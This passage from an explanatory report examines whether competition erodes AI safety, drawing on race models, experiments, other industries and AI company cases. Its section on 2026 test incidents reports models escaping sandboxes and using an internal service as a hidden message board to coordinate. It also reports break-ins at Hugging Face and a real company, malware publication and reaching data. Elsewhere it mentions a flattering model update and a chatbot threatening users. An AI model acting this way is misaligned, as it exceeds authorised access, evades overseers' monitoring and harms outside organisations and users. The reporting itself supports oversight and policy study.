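| Half of what safety costs in speed comes back as other advantages | 2Δ/e | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A disaster ruins only the team that causes it | (1 + Δ)/(1 + e) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

#### One winner

If the runner-up keeps plenty of customers, losing matters less, which has the same effect as lower enmity. This describes the AI industry so far better than a winner-take-all race does, since three companies share the frontier. But teams act on what they expect, so executives who believe the next lead will be permanent still have winner-take-all incentives.

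*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms earn profits continuously, and the risk of disaster appears only when the more advanced firm goes beyond the limit of what safety research can handle. Suppose that profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced and by 5% if both stayed within that limit. If racing carried a constant risk of disaster above about 5% a year, both would do better by staying within the limit.

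Whether firms race or hold back depends on the level of risk. They race when it is low, but when it is high, only holding back is stable, even without a regulator. In between, either can happen, so each firm's choice depends heavily on what it expects the other to do. Holding back becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a cheater can build up a lead before its rival responds. Secrecy is therefore harmful in this model, in contrast to Armstrong and colleagues' result.

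Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much the prize matters. In the model, three laboratories race through the last stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would extend this stage to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%. Removing the contest for the prize achieves more than 90% of that reduction. This share falls to 69% if the model instead assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and it is also smaller if each laboratory is first made to bear all the harm it causes.

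The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at that speed. The calculation therefore divides up the causes within one pessimistic scenario, but it cannot show that real laboratories behave this way.

Having more than one dangerous project can also make things worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model so that safety depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's, as it would if both states tested a dangerous weapon. If both states' precautions count equally, enmity is 1 and neither state knows its capability, each state takes half as many precautions as in the original model, because its rival gets much of the benefit.

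#### Harm shared by all

In the original model, a disaster caused by the leader ruins both teams, so the follower gains nothing from it. Suppose instead that a disaster ruins only the team that causes it, and that the follower can then finish safely and get the full prize. Letting the leader go first is now worth s(1 − e) + (1 − s), or 1 − es, to the follower, which undercuts the leader only if s − Δ is greater than that. Even at e = 1, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.2.

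Tan makes a similar point about the race to AGI in *The Suicide Region*. If ruin hits a developer equally whether it or its rival causes it, the prospect of ruin doesn't affect the developer's decision to go first. The race stops only if the loss falls specifically on the developer that races. This supports making developers legally liable for the damage they cause, although liability can do little about a disaster that destroys both the company and the courts.

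Shared harm does not always lead to a race, however. A state that prefers mutual restraint to racing will hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, a situation that *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls a "trust dilemma". *The Selfish Moratorium* likewise argues that racing is not always best, even for a country that cares only about itself. The outcome depends on whether one side can gain by racing while the other holds back, and it has little to gain if doing so is likely to end in disaster or war.

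#### Safety always slows progress

Some precautions also make a product better. A model that reliably follows instructions is safer and more useful, and testing can reveal faults that would have caused delays later. If these benefits offset half the speed a team gives up, the leader in the example can be twice as safe at e = 0.5 or e = 1. If they offset all of it, the team has no reason to skip precautions.

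Customers who pay for safety have the same effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a market in which an AI provider charges subscription fees to firms that compete for customers. Competition leads these firms to spend more on safety than they would if they maximised their joint profit. It also reduces their profits, which leaves them less money for safety. The provider's own spending on safety makes all the firms' products safer. The firms cut back somewhat when the provider spends more, but the total does not fall.

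Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it, and they have most reason to pay for protection against harm to themselves. A hospital will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses. It has much less reason to pay for a lower chance that AI escapes human control, because it would bear the whole extra cost while others got nearly all the benefit.

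## How do people behave in races, in experiments and in other fields?

Real people lose their nerve and misjudge risks, unlike the competitors in most mathematical models. To find out whether racing makes people less careful, researchers have put volunteers into a simplified AI race and studied scientists and businesses in real competition.

### A race game for small stakes

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, put them in pairs and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, worth one step, and Unsafe development, worth one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players could not plan around a known final round.

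The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Players also earned up to 2.4 points each round, and choosing Unsafe always earned more that round than choosing Safe.

But Unsafe choices carried a risk of a "setback", which wiped out everything the player had earned in the game. Players who lost the race did not face this risk. For a winner, the chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance.

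Even at the 90% maximum, a single Unsafe choice was tempting. In a nine-round game, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 points each. If one chose Unsafe once, that player would win by half a step with only a 10% chance of a setback, and could expect about 99 points, while the rival would get 8.6. But if both always chose Unsafe, each could expect only about 7 points.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general taste for risk, measured with a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups.

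Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. However, the researchers added this group after seeing the earlier results, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. Once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks, the difference was no longer statistically significant. People may well respond to the level of risk, but this experiment is weak evidence either way.

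### Retaliation and falling behind

The more interesting results come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In an exploratory analysis, researchers look for patterns they did not predict, and these are more likely to be flukes.

Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficient was about 0.61, which multiplies the odds by 1.8. If a player would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, a rival's Unsafe move raised that to about 65%. (The figure applies to players who had chosen Safe in the previous round.)

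The effect was smaller in the type of model the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that model, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds by only 1.3, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks. Retaliation is still plausible, because many people in other repeated games copy their opponent's last move.

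Fernández Domingos and Han put a different finding in their title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. The evidence for it is weaker. In their fullest model, the effect of a player's position depended on what both players had just done. Adding up the published coefficients gives these results:

| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step ahead |
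|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −26% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +23% |

If falling behind generally made people reckless, all four numbers would be clearly negative. The first is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance (p = 0.113) if the model leaves out each player's first-round choice. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. This may be because people who often chose Unsafe tended to get ahead by doing so.

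The rules also favoured the claim in the title, because only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, so someone far behind had little to lose by choosing Unsafe. In a real AI race, a developer in second place could still cause a disaster.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. To measure that, researchers would need a comparison group that faced the same choices without a rival.

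Another limitation is that players risked only their own money. A company whose model helps a criminal attack a hospital might suffer only a small part of the harm, which could make it less careful than the players were. But some people who would gamble with their own £2 would hesitate to put strangers in danger.

### Biologists who fear being beaten

Scientists race to publish first, and their careers depend partly on winning. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A biologist grows a crystal of the protein, exposes it to X-rays, and builds a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. Rushing can lower the quality of the crystal or the model.

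This field is unusually easy to study because biologists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores the quality of each structure. Hill and Stein combined three scores: how much detail the X-ray data show, how well the model fits data not used to build it, and how many of its bond angles are implausible. They studied 20,434 newly solved structures.

They expected the most important proteins to attract the most competition. To rank proteins by importance, they predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts that biologists knew beforehand, such as the species and the number of earlier papers on the protein. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

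The important structures were about 60% more likely to be in a race. Hill and Stein counted a structure as in a race if a second team had already deposited the same structure when the first team's came out. Biologists finished the important structures about two and a half months sooner and at a quality 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would take an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

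Structures of important proteins might be of lower quality because those proteins are harder to solve. Hill and Stein therefore looked at publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups cared less about being first and published only about a fifth of their structures in journals. The quality of their structures also fell as importance rose, but less steeply than for other teams. The difference between the two trends, 0.4 standard deviations, is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition. The estimate is good if the difficulty of the proteins affected both kinds of team about equally.

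The result is less clear when structures that were actually in a race are compared directly with the others. They took about five months less, but their quality was not significantly lower. Hill and Stein attribute this to a noisy measure of competition, since a biologist may hurry because of a rival who doesn't exist. That is probably part of the explanation, but noise should hide about the same share of both effects, and the effect on speed was clear. Perhaps proteins that two teams managed to solve at the same time were also easier, which would have hidden some of the loss in quality.

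Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment, which avoids this problem by assigning rivals at random. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told some of them that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing. Those biologists expected to finish in 11 months instead of 17. They also planned fewer checks, but their score for care was only 3.4% lower. The results were similar in most of the other fields surveyed. Because the project was imaginary, the answers may understate how much less careful people are in practice. Still, people seem to speed up much more than they cut back on checking.

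The penalty for losing was moderate. Hill and Stein found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) that the beaten team's paper received 21% fewer citations. A race can therefore reduce quality even when second place is worth nearly as much as first, so having several AI companies at the frontier is less reassuring.

Other biologists later repaired most of the damage by solving the same protein structures again. The economists estimate that the repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, because a better structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment.

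### Inspectors who want the customer back

Competition can also lower standards when nobody is trying to finish first. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests that private stations in New York State carried out between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on price. But many also repaired cars, which was worth far more to them than the fee, and drivers were 11% less likely to return the next year if their car had failed.

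An inspector could pass a polluting car by erasing its stored fault codes before the test. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so for each extra competitor, about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead.

The evidence fits competition for customers better than it fits differences between neighbourhoods, such as cleaner cars in busy areas or inspectors there learning tricks from one another. Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars and utility vans. These stations had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Competition also made little difference for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switched stations, and more difference for cars whose tests were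 easier to manipulate.

New stations responded to competition with more leniency than established ones did. They needed customers and could not attract them with a low introductory price. Polborn's model would predict a similar pattern if newcomers to the AI industry were more reckless than the existing companies.

New York did supervise its inspectors. In 2010 officials carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. This did not remove the effect of competition. Stricter limits on pollution might not have helped much either if inspectors could adjust the test results. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

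Competition often improves quality when customers want it and can recognise it. Bennett and colleagues cite research showing that supermarkets with more competitors keep their shelves better stocked. The emissions stations also gave customers what they wanted, a pass, but the pollution harmed everyone who breathed the air.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul plane that burned much less fuel. Boeing had been considering a completely new plane. But in July 2011 American Airlines, a longstanding Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 jets from Airbus. Within weeks, Boeing decided to put new engines on its old 737, which would be quicker and cheaper than developing a new plane.

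The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing did not describe it in the pilots' manual. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the new model required pilots to train in a simulator, so the company had a strong reason to present the MAX as almost the same as the previous model.

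Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that pressure to compete with the A320neo had contributed to the crashes. It also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety review on its behalf.

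Competition with Airbus clearly contributed, but it doesn't explain everything, since Airbus was in the same contest and did not produce a plane with a comparable flaw. Being behind may have mattered, because Boeing was losing orders and had less time, but one case cannot settle that. Weak oversight and poor engineering decisions might have caused an accident even without a rival, though Boeing would have had less reason to avoid simulator training.

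The crashes also made hurrying a bad business decision. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. A loss that large should deter almost any company, but only if its managers expect the failure. Boeing's managers apparently thought pilots would handle an MCAS malfunction as they would a familiar fault.

### Why flying stayed safe

Commercial flying as a whole is a good example of an industry in which competition has not reduced safety. In 1978 the United States passed a law that ended government control of airlines' fares and routes. Airlines have competed on price ever since, yet flying has become much safer. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, puts the risk of dying on an American airline over a recent five-year period at almost zero.

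Several things protect airline passengers from the effects of price competition. A crash is impossible to hide, and independent investigators publish its causes. Airlines and manufacturers can face enormous lawsuits, and regulators can ground a whole fleet. Pilots share the passengers' danger. Airlines also exchange data about near misses, because a crash at one airline can frighten customers away from all of them.

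The rules are also strict. The FAA allows flight-control systems one failure in a billion hours, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* in Communications of the ACM. At that rate, a fleet of ten thousand planes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would expect about one such failure every 33 years. But a strict standard works only when the regulator applies it. Boeing did not classify MCAS as a safety-critical system, so MCAS escaped the closest scrutiny.

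Aviation has been particularly cautious about AI. *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025) reports that AI is so far permitted only in aviation tasks unrelated to safety, and that the rules ban machine learning during flight. Airlines and manufacturers could save money by automating more of a pilot's work, yet none has raced to put a learning system in control of a passenger jet. This suggests that a rule can keep a dangerous shortcut out of a competitive industry, provided the regulator can inspect the product before anyone uses it. It is weak evidence of how companies would behave if they were free to choose.

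### Which conditions hold for AI?

These cases suggest that competition lowers safety when competitors can win something valuable by being careless, when customers cannot see the danger or do not mind it, and when the harm falls mostly on others. Outside checks can prevent this if the people doing them do not depend on the company's success.

| | Protein structures | Emissions tests | Boeing 737 MAX | Frontier AI |
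|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can haste or laxity win? | Credit for a discovery | Repair business | Orders from airlines | Customers, investors and staff |
| Can customers or users see the problem? | Yes, if they check the scores | Yes, but they want a pass | Not before the crashes | Often for everyday errors, rarely for severe dangers |
| Who bears most of the harm? | Later researchers | The public | Passengers and crew, then Boeing | Users for everyday errors, the public for severe ones |
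| Who checks the work? | Journals and the archive | The station that wants the customer | Partly Boeing's own employees | Mostly the developer, with some outside testers |
| Does failure come to light? | Often, when others solve the protein again | Seldom | Yes, after a crash | Sometimes |

For ordinary mistakes, AI resembles the supermarkets, since a company soon notices if a model's code doesn't work and can switch to a competitor.

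Severe misuse looks more like the emissions tests. Some customers will prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, most for harmless reasons. A developer that loosens its safeguards to please them would also help the few who want to attack a computer network or make a weapon. The developer would gain all the extra customers but bear only part of the harm.

Checking is the condition governments could change most easily. A developer that tests its own model is in much the same position as Boeing's employees were, and a tester who relies on the developer for access may hesitate to publish bad news. The American vetting scheme is voluntary. The European Union's powers are closer to an aviation regulator's because the Commission can take a model off the market, but a model does not need the Commission's approval before release, whereas each type of aircraft needs the FAA's.

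Liability is also weaker for AI than for flying. From 9 December 2026, EU countries are due to apply a directive that should make lawsuits easier, by letting people claim compensation for harm from defective software, including AI, without proving that the maker was negligent. But victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used, or whether the attack would have succeeded without it, whereas investigators can usually work out which part of a plane failed.

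The aviation industry also learned much of what it knows from accidents. Higgins estimates that about 185,000 people have died in civilian crashes since powered flight began, and each investigation gave engineers a chance to prevent the next crash. AI developers can also learn from small failures, if they report them. But they cannot rely on learning from failures that might kill millions of people or put an AI system beyond human control, because the first one could be too large to recover from.

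## Has competition led AI companies to release unsafe systems?

Hardly any case clearly meets all three conditions for blaming competition for an unsafe AI system: the company shortened, skipped or dropped a safety step, competition is cited as the reason in documents or by insiders, and harm followed.

The hardest question to answer is whether competition contributed to an unsafe release, because companies seldom discuss the subject in public. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that almost no company acknowledged the risk of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety. The sample leaves out unlisted developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it suggests that a company's silence about competition is weak evidence that competition played no part.

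### Launches against the clock

Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Within days the chatbot had threatened users and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. The newspaper later reported on an internal email in which a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. Nobody has shown that the chatbot did lasting damage.

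In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a single week to meet a May launch date. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI sometimes gave testers only days to evaluate its models, when it had once given them months. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, and one tester said some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some people testing the o3 model had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure for the shorter testing. METR, an outside organization that tested o3, also described its time with the model as relatively short.

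OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. This is plausible, but automation mostly speeds up existing tests. It helps less with finding dangers that nobody has thought of, such as those that took two months to find in GPT-4. The reports are fairly good evidence that OpenAI shortened a safety step because of competition, although most of the sources were anonymous.

Courts are considering whether the shorter tests caused harm. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged their son and that OpenAI had rushed the model's launch to beat Google. OpenAI denies responsibility. Even if OpenAI did rush the launch, a court would still have to decide whether longer tests would have revealed a danger that developed over months of conversation.

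Another GPT-4o case involved a different motive. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explained that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but that it had no specific test for flattery and released the update because users in trials liked it. OpenAI did not mention any rival. The case is closer to that of the emissions stations that passed polluting cars to please their customers than to a race to launch first.

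### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually publish a report, often called a model card or system card, on a new model's dangers and the tests they ran. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google said it had tested the model before release and described the first version as experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report and published one in August. xAI had also missed its self-imposed May deadline for finishing its safety framework, the rules a company sets for testing and protecting its more dangerous models.

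When a company publishes its report late, outsiders cannot check its tests while the first users try the model, though the delay does not prove that the company skipped the tests. Critics, including researchers at rival companies, blamed the race, but neither Google nor xAI gave that reason. An earlier version of Grok praised Hitler on the social network X the day before Grok 4's launch, so the missing Grok 4 report cannot have caused that incident. xAI blamed a change to the chatbot's instructions.

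### Rules that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy, like OpenAI's, already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework also made its adoption of protections depend partly on what other developers did.

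A reasonable argument for such clauses is that a company prevents little harm by withholding a dangerous ability that criminals can already get from another company's model. But this argument works only for dangers that the first model has made equally available to everyone. It does not apply to the risk that a company loses control of its own model, because each additional careless developer adds another chance of that happening. The clauses show that companies planned for a race to the bottom, but not that any company has used them.

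In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment it had made in 2023 to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. TBPN Digest (2026) reported that the company cited competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* described the change as a choice to race rather than delay risky AI. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were pressing ahead.

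This is the clearest documented case of a company weakening a safety rule because of competition, since the company itself cited competition as the reason. The practical effect is harder to judge because Anthropic had never had to pause under the old rule. If Anthropic expected to break its promise under pressure, it may have been right to withdraw it openly. But employees and outsiders could have used the old promise to hold the company accountable.

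In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin says Anthropic and OpenAI are in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, where neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. Martin adds that both have been preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gives them another reason not to slow down.

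### Break-ins during tests

In 2026, several companies' models broke into the computers of real outside organisations during safety tests. The tests were not public releases, but they involved powerful models that the companies were already running.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the most elaborate case. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model on hacking puzzles in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). The only route out was an internal service that let the models download software. Copies of the model used flaws in that service to reach the internet. They also turned the service into a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up work. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, looking for answers to the puzzles. Most of the puzzles they discussed came from a group of 198 that none of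 OpenAI's models had solved.

OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards that protect its public products or its system for monitoring the models' written reasoning. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI also missed warnings. A team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the models' activity crashed the download service, and engineers rebuilt it and restarted the tests without understanding what had happened. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

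The quick restart could be a sign of hurry, but OpenAI attributes it to poor communication, since the leaders handling the crash did not know about the earlier warnings. Outside investigators could not settle the question. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes most of the weeks when OpenAI missed the warnings, where an investigator would look for signs of haste.

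After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its incidents had a simpler cause. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside partner that built the tests, had left internet access open. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached several hundred rows of the company's data.

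At first Anthropic called these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend). In September it partly retracted that view after finding a fourth incident. It now thought the models had misread evidence in ways that seemed to justify continuing. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

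Bad configuration explains how the models reached the internet, and misalignment helps explain what they did next, but neither is evidence that competition played a part. Anthropic says it could have checked every route to the internet beforehand and monitored the tests as they ran, but it has not said that it skipped these precautions to save time.

A similar case occurred at the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice at the time. The case suggests that careful people can underestimate these models even when they have no rival. Competition may still have contributed indirectly,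 by leading companies to build such capable models before anyone had built suitable places to test them.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models broke into computer systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and an Indian Express report on Gemini the following month.

### What outsiders concluded about Anthropic

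Anthropic draws particular scrutiny because it presents itself as a safety-minded company. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that misalignment in its models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One supporting claim was that severe, widespread misalignment that nobody had noticed was "very unlikely".

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

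The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. The reviewers did not blame competition. If they are right, though, Anthropic's margin of safety will shrink as its models improve, and competition speeds up that improvement.

On 18 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned share sale, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety announced that it had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning about it, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the signatories a rare coalition. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and, as Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, a leading advocate of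 faster AI development known online as Beff Jezos.

The statement is a judgement on facts that were mostly already public, so the number of famous signatories adds little evidence. Some signatories also lead companies that compete with Anthropic. Still, the accusation of racing has support. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at the company with Amodei's calls for a slowdown. The accusation about lobbying is more debatable. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

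Insiders have made similar accusations. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) quotes an essay from the same month in which Amodei wrote that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can make AI's risks more acute. In these statements, neither man identified a test that a company had skipped.

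### The cases compared

| Case | Did someone shorten, skip or drop a safety step? | Does a document or insider name competition? | Did harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, 2023 | Unclear | Yes, an internal email | Threats to users, no lasting damage shown |
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Yes, according to employees | Only in allegations | Disputed in court |
| o3 testing, 2025 | Yes, according to testers | Yes, anonymous sources | None shown |
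| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Yes, OpenAI overrode testers' doubts | No | Yes, some bad advice |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 reports, 2025 | Late publication | Only critics | None shown |
| Anthropic's pause commitment, 2026 | Yes | Yes, the company | None shown |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes, missing safeguards and monitoring | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's test incidents, 2026 | Yes, incomplete checks | No | Yes |
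| UK AI Security Institute test, 2026 | Internet access left open on purpose | No, and it had no rival | Yes |

Nobody has shown serious harm in the cases where someone cites competition as a factor, and the people involved in cases that clearly harmed outsiders have not cited it. The public record is therefore much stronger evidence that competition has weakened safety practices than that it has already caused serious damage.

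### When companies held back

Companies have also delayed or restricted models for the sake of safety. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, even though the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open model that same day. OpenAI released its model in August. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, and OpenAI limits who can use the more permissive GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers lose revenue when they withhold a model, but they can reduce the loss by using it internally or selling access to selected customers.

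OpenAI's pauses are better evidence because they slowed the development of new models. In August 2026 it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. OpenAI said this caused significant costs and delays. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), training of its most advanced models now runs without live internet access.

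No law required these pauses, and OpenAI stayed in the race, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A leading company can apparently stop for a few weeks without a ruinous loss. But both pauses followed failures, so they show that a company can react to danger despite competition, which is easier than slowing down before anything has gone wrong. Altman also said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. Anthropic continued with its own, which Karpf took as a sign that Amodei's worries come second to commercial ambitions.

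Safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do if a model proves dangerous, have spread as well. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies, including Zhipu from China, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. Before that, several leading companies had no public rule of this kind.

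Anthropic calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". It argues that a safety-minded company has to stay at the frontier because rivals, customers and governments will copy a leader's practices and ignore those of a company that has fallen behind. The order in which the frameworks appeared fits that account. But the British government was also asking developers for safety policies in 2023, so some developers might have published frameworks without Anthropic's example.

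If companies copy each other's safety improvements, they may also follow when a competitor weakens its safeguards. Rivals have less reason to keep their safety commitments when the company best known for such commitments drops one. Another strong competitor also puts pressure on everyone else to move faster. To justify its place in the race, Anthropic would need to improve other companies' behaviour enough to outweigh the pressure it adds, and nobody has measured either effect.

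Safety rankings show that a leading AI company can also have relatively good safety practices. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, with a C+ and a score of 2.66. xAI scored 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33, all failing grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* also records that xAI fell from fourth to seventh while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

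Companies further from the frontier may have scored low because those that are behind take more risks, or because richer companies can afford larger safety teams and more paperwork. A high rank does not mean that a company is safe, either. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that even the best performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, signed the November statement against Anthropic although the institute had ranked it first.

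Mistral objects that the index penalises open-weight developers, arguing that their customers can add the safety controls they need. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral also warned against letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. Customers' own controls can work well for a bank that wants a reliable assistant, but they don't protect against a criminal who downloads the model and removes its safeguards.

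### Do Chinese developers show the same pattern?

Chinese developers have historically published much less about safety. *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), by Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 3.6% of them, or about 31, came with a safety report.

In the United States, OpenAI shortened tests it had once run for months, and Anthropic dropped a promise. Most Chinese companies, by contrast, had made fewer public commitments, so outsiders cannot tell whether competition weakened their practices or whether those practices had never been stronger. Chinese companies may also have focused on political content and public opinion because the government's required assessments have concentrated on them. Some companies may run tests without publishing them.

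Practice has recently improved, although competition has not let up. Thorbecke lists several examples from late 2026:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests of severe risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
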